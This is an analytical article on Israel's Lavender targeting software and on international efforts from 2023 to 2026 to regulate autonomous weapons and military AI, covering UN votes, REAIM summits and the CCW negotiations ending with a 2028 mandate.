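Fortune (2024) contrasted Lavender with the "Terminator-style" weapons that had dominated expert warnings for years. The difference also matters in law, because Lavender identified people and arguably selected them but did not attack them. An officer approved the strike and an aircrew dropped the bomb. The Red Cross excludes decision-support systems from its definition of autonomous weapons, but separately asks that such software support human judgment without replacing it. Stop Killer Robots also accepted in April 2024 that Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, though it found the reports deeply concerning.

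So even a strict treaty would probably not have applied. If an army connected "Where's Daddy?" to a drone that attacked each marked man as he came home, the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover the system. If the army then added an officer who approved each attack after 20 seconds, the ban might no longer apply, although the drone would kill almost all the same people. This gap would give armies a reason to keep a person in the process only to avoid the ban.

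Treaty advocates therefore argue that a person who approves a strike in seconds controls it in name only. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in April 2024 that he was deeply troubled by the reports and that life-and-death decisions about families should not be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms". *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that a signature on each strike reveals very little about who is dying or why. The international lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argued in 2024 that the focus on autonomous weapons had left decision-support software largely unregulated, and that states should address it too.

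Critics often attribute the quick approvals to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to question it. B.'s account partly fits, since officers checked more carefully at first and stopped once the program seemed to be "getting it right". But the army had also told them they did not need to check further, and their superiors were shouting for more targets. Training officers to be more sceptical of software would not have changed those instructions.

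A rule on decision support would have to specify what evidence an officer must examine before approving a strike. Requiring a minimum time per name would be simpler but less effective, because an officer can spend ten minutes on a file with little evidence in it and learn nothing. Compliance might be easier to check than with drones, because software in a headquarters can log which files an officer opened and for how long. Investigators would still need the army to hand over the logs.

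### Whether existing law is enough

Treaty sceptics reply that international humanitarian law already forbids what the officers describe, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An army that checks only whether a voice is male has not done that, whatever software it uses. The Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) calls the officers' accounts "exceptionally troubling" if taken at face value. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that finds Lavender violates the law. If that analysis is right, enforcing existing law in Gaza was more important than writing new rules.

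The sceptics have a strong argument about the crudest cases, but the law is less clear about statistical error. It does not specify how certain an attacker must be, so an army can argue that 90 per cent is enough for a junior militant, and some of the officers thought it was. B. trusted the program's statistics more than the judgment of a soldier who had just lost a friend. The law does not put a number on excessive civilian harm either. Peter Gersten, an American general in the war against Islamic State, said that his limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

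Ben Daniel raises a different problem: lawyers review attacks one at a time. Several thousand strikes could each pass review yet together kill on a scale that no reviewer had considered. This is a weakness in the law, but a treaty on autonomous weapons would not address it.

Sceptics also argue that software can make attacks more precise, and RUSI agrees that it could. The IDF promised that the Gospel would allow strikes with "minimal damage to non-combatants". But three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on the junior militants whom Lavender had marked, to save the expensive guided ones. Software that chose targets more accurately would have done little to protect the neighbours if the bomb destroyed the whole building.

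### Software or policy

The order of events suggests that the policy came first. The army raised the limit on civilian deaths on the day of the Hamas attack. According to a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that Ben Daniel cites, about 48 hours into the war Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said, "I don't care about targets." After two weeks of bombing, around the time the army gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists, the counted dead in Gaza already included 1,903 children and about 1,000 women. Officers may have been using the Gospel by then, and Lavender as an aid, but 20-second approvals cannot explain most of those deaths.

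B. said that after the first week, the army cut the number of civilian deaths it would accept per strike from 15 to five. Attacks became "really difficult" because a family at home put the house over the limit. Then the army raised the number again. This was close to an experiment on the effect of the limit, since B. mentioned no change in the software. The army later ended the mass strikes on junior militants because of American pressure, a wish to save bombs, and the destruction of the homes it relied on to track them. None of the officers said that the army had lost confidence in Lavender.

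Still, the policy depended on the software. Abraham told The New Yorker that without it there was no way to mark more than 30,000 people to be killed at home and know when each of them walked in. Commanders raised the death toll by issuing orders that increased the number of civilians killed in each strike, and the software let them carry out far more strikes than officers could have managed by hand. People also contributed to the software's mistakes by setting the threshold and labelling civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data.

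The share of deaths attributable to the software is still unknown. By February 2026 Gaza's health ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. Nobody has published how many of those people died in strikes that began with a rating from Lavender.

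## What governments did, 2023 to 2026

Most governments had taken a position on a treaty before either war began, so a vote against a treaty in 2025 is not by itself a reaction to Ukraine or Gaza. The timing of changes in position is more informative, and the clearest record of it is in the UN General Assembly, which has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The Assembly decides by majority, so a single country can't block a resolution there as it can in the CCW, but these resolutions are not binding.

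### Four votes in New York

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 (First Committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

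The 2026 figures are from the 29 October vote in the First Committee, where all UN members vote on disarmament drafts before the full Assembly does.

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one. Israel went from abstaining to voting against. Bruun and colleagues think the likely reasons include the change of US administration, rising geopolitical tension and each country's objections to the wording. The timing best fits the change of administration. In December 2024, almost three years into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and nearly 14 months into Israel's bombing of Gaza, the United States still voted in favour. A new president took office the following month. Israel may simply have followed its main ally. The wars could still have contributed, since drones with terminal guidance became much more common during 2025, but they can't easily explain why both votes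 changed that year.

India moved the other way. It opposed the first resolution, but in 2025 it neither voted against nor abstained.

The resolutions also became more demanding. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW to finish its draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text called on it to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), and support barely fell. But "instrument" can mean a voluntary code as well as a treaty, so a government could support the resolution without wanting binding rules. Three weeks later in Geneva, about 100 countries backed binding rules, fewer than had voted for the resolution. Part of the gap is due to membership, since the CCW has 128 parties and the UN has 193 members.

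### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered Lavender, but governments were also discussing military AI more broadly. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea launched a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. This was a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine but almost eight months before the Gaza war began, so the Gaza war could not have prompted the summits.

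The same two countries took the subject to the General Assembly in 2024. Their resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Only 31 states replied, while 73 had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military AI.

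The resulting report, published in June 2025, covers much of what worried critics of Israel's targeting software. States listed shorter time for targeting decisions and loss of human control among the dangers, and they wanted further talks on AI that directly supports combat. The benefits they listed included better precision and fewer errors than people make. Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva the following June. The United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against.

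Poland and Turkey co-sponsored that resolution but abstained on the one about autonomous weapons, adopted the same day. They were evidently willing to discuss military AI in general, but more cautious about a text that could lead to negotiations on one class of weapons.

At the third REAIM summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration. The United States and China did not. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but feared holding back while their adversaries went ahead.

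The term comes from game theory, and some invented numbers show how it works. Two rival states each gain 3 points a year if both hold back from building a weapon, and 1 point if both build it. If only one builds, it gains 4 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by building whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. So both build and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get by holding back.

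A rival's likely response can change the calculation. If both states keep an agreement to hold back, each gets 30 points over ten years. A state that cheats from the first year gets 4 points a year until its rival finds out and starts building too, and 1 point a year after that. It comes out ahead only if it stays undetected for at least seven years. Few governments could hide a missile factory for that long, but hiding an update to a drone's software might be easier. The dilemma is therefore a stronger argument against limits that nobody can check than against limits in general.

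It also explains a refusal to give up weapons better than a refusal to sign a non-binding declaration. The United States had the same rivals in 2023, when it led its own voluntary political declaration on military AI. As with the votes in New York, the change of administration is a simpler explanation.

### Three disputed terms in the Geneva draft

Advocates of a treaty also tried to build pressure outside the CCW. In April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna that drew more than 140 states and produced a chair's summary but no commitments. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, compared the moment to the one that faced Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. The conference opened 26 days after +972 Magazine published its report on Lavender. The report made the subject more topical, but Austria must have planned so large a meeting well before it appeared.

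In May 2025, 96 states attended two days of consultations at UN headquarters in New York. They could discuss matters that the CCW mostly leaves aside, such as police use of autonomous weapons and the risk that armed groups will acquire them. Most still preferred to keep the main talks in Geneva.

The Group of Governmental Experts there had a mandate from 2024 to 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations went through it.

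One dispute was about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it in the description of the weapons because it is in the group's title and mandate. Most other states wanted to remove it because whether a weapon kills depends on how an army uses it. A narrow reading could exclude weapons that wound people or wreck buildings, as well as systems like Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which destroys drones. The Red Cross suggested keeping the word and adding that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded. Even Israel and the United States initially supported this.

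The argument over whether the definition should include "identify" is more relevant to the drones in Ukraine. The states that want the word are trying to exclude guided missiles, and drones with terminal guidance raise the same difficulty. Any army buying such drones in large numbers has a reason to want a definition that clearly excludes them.

The chair proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" to describe the human role, and most states accepted it but disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that international humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control. The United States called the phrase useful guidance on how to comply with that law. If the United States is right, an army could use a machine without human control wherever it could show that doing so complied with the law. India and Israel asked whether the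 phrase would apply during design, deployment and use alike.

Neither war seems to have created these disagreements. The United States and Israel rejected the phrase "human control" in 2021, before drones in Ukraine began finishing attacks without a remote pilot.

### Who wanted to negotiate

In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that the number had risen above 70. The original statement left open whether the result of negotiations should be legally binding, which helps explain why France and Germany could sign it.

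The list of signatories is a useful test of whether fear of Russia turns governments against limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which were all leaving the landmine treaty, did not sign. Finland was leaving it too and has the longest border with Russia of any EU country, but it signed, as did Norway. A government can evidently want landmines again and still favour talks on autonomous weapons. Of the five countries leaving the treaty, only Poland abstained in the General Assembly that December, and none voted against.

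Ukraine did not sign the statement either. In December 2025 it neither opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or missed the vote. It was not among the five opponents in October 2026. It did co-sponsor the broader 2025 resolution on military AI. This record shows caution rather than open opposition, and it doesn't support the idea that a country fighting for survival must reject any discussion of limits.

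On 4 September 2026, Le Poidevin (2026) reported doubts that the expert group would agree on anything, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The group finished its work the next day. All 128 countries accepted a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused leading countries of stalling.

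*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) calls the September report "heavily watered-down" and blames the two countries for gradually weakening it. Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgment is partisan, though his accounts of the talks are the most detailed available. Even so, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which support a treaty, named the report's set of elements as the starting point when they proposed negotiations in October.

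### The road to the November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what would follow the group's expiring mandate. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the seven countries' proposal for 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. The proposal listed no prohibitions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed allowing more time, with 15 days in 2027, 15 in 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines.

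Russia's war in Ukraine then led to a dispute over observers' speaking rights at the conference. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day, "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted any state to be able to stop them. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States and Britain also objected, so Russia and the United States did not always act as a bloc. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda.

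Russia again blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). Delegates got around the veto by negotiating informally, without the observers. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. A month earlier, the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

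Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Amnesty had counted 68 in December 2021. The wars may have persuaded some of the roughly 30 additional states, but the tallies don't show why any of them supported an agreement, and campaigners had also been lobbying them for five years.

The opposition had changed much less. EU diplomats named the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, along with Russia, as resisting binding rules. All of them had resisted or urged caution in 2021. France, which had also warned against regulating too early in 2021, now wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany backed an "international instrument" but did not call for a binding protocol. Both positions were compatible with the statement France and Germany had signed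 in 2025, but weaker than what the seven countries in favor of binding rules wanted.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold reconstructs how the proposed task changed over the last two days:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
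| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would "specify" and "codify" existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A plain protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
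| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The majority made its most important concession on Friday night, before the final argument over "negotiate", when it gave up the word "protocol". After that, the mandate no longer promised a treaty, whichever verb it used. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Ireland softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow negotiations of any kind. Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but he describes only Russian objections in his account of the last hours.

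The expert group must now report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any party can still block a binding one.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol. If states had followed that advice, the group's mandate would have expired without a replacement. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", as Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports.

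The wording of earlier mandates partly supports that view. The CCW's parties told the group to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021, to formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and to elaborate an instrument in 2026. They have moved towards a text of some kind but are no closer to agreeing that it should bind them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

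Campaigners cited events on the battlefield to argue that the delay was dangerous. Nicole van Rooijen said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase fits the software Israel used in Gaza, but the new mandate is about lethal autonomous weapons, so even a successful agreement might not cover such software. Stanciuc reports a broader claim by campaigners that killer robots have been tested or used in both Ukraine and Gaza. The evidence about Lavender doesn't support the claim about Gaza. Activists quoted by ABC News said more cautiously that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used.

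Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, made the argument about speed without referring to either war: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

Some of the treaty's supporters had already begun to look outside the CCW. According to Løvold, Grete Herlofson, the Norwegian Red Cross's secretary-general, said in a radio interview two days before the conference opened that she did not expect the United States or Russia to accept legal limits there. She urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process, modelled on the ones that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.
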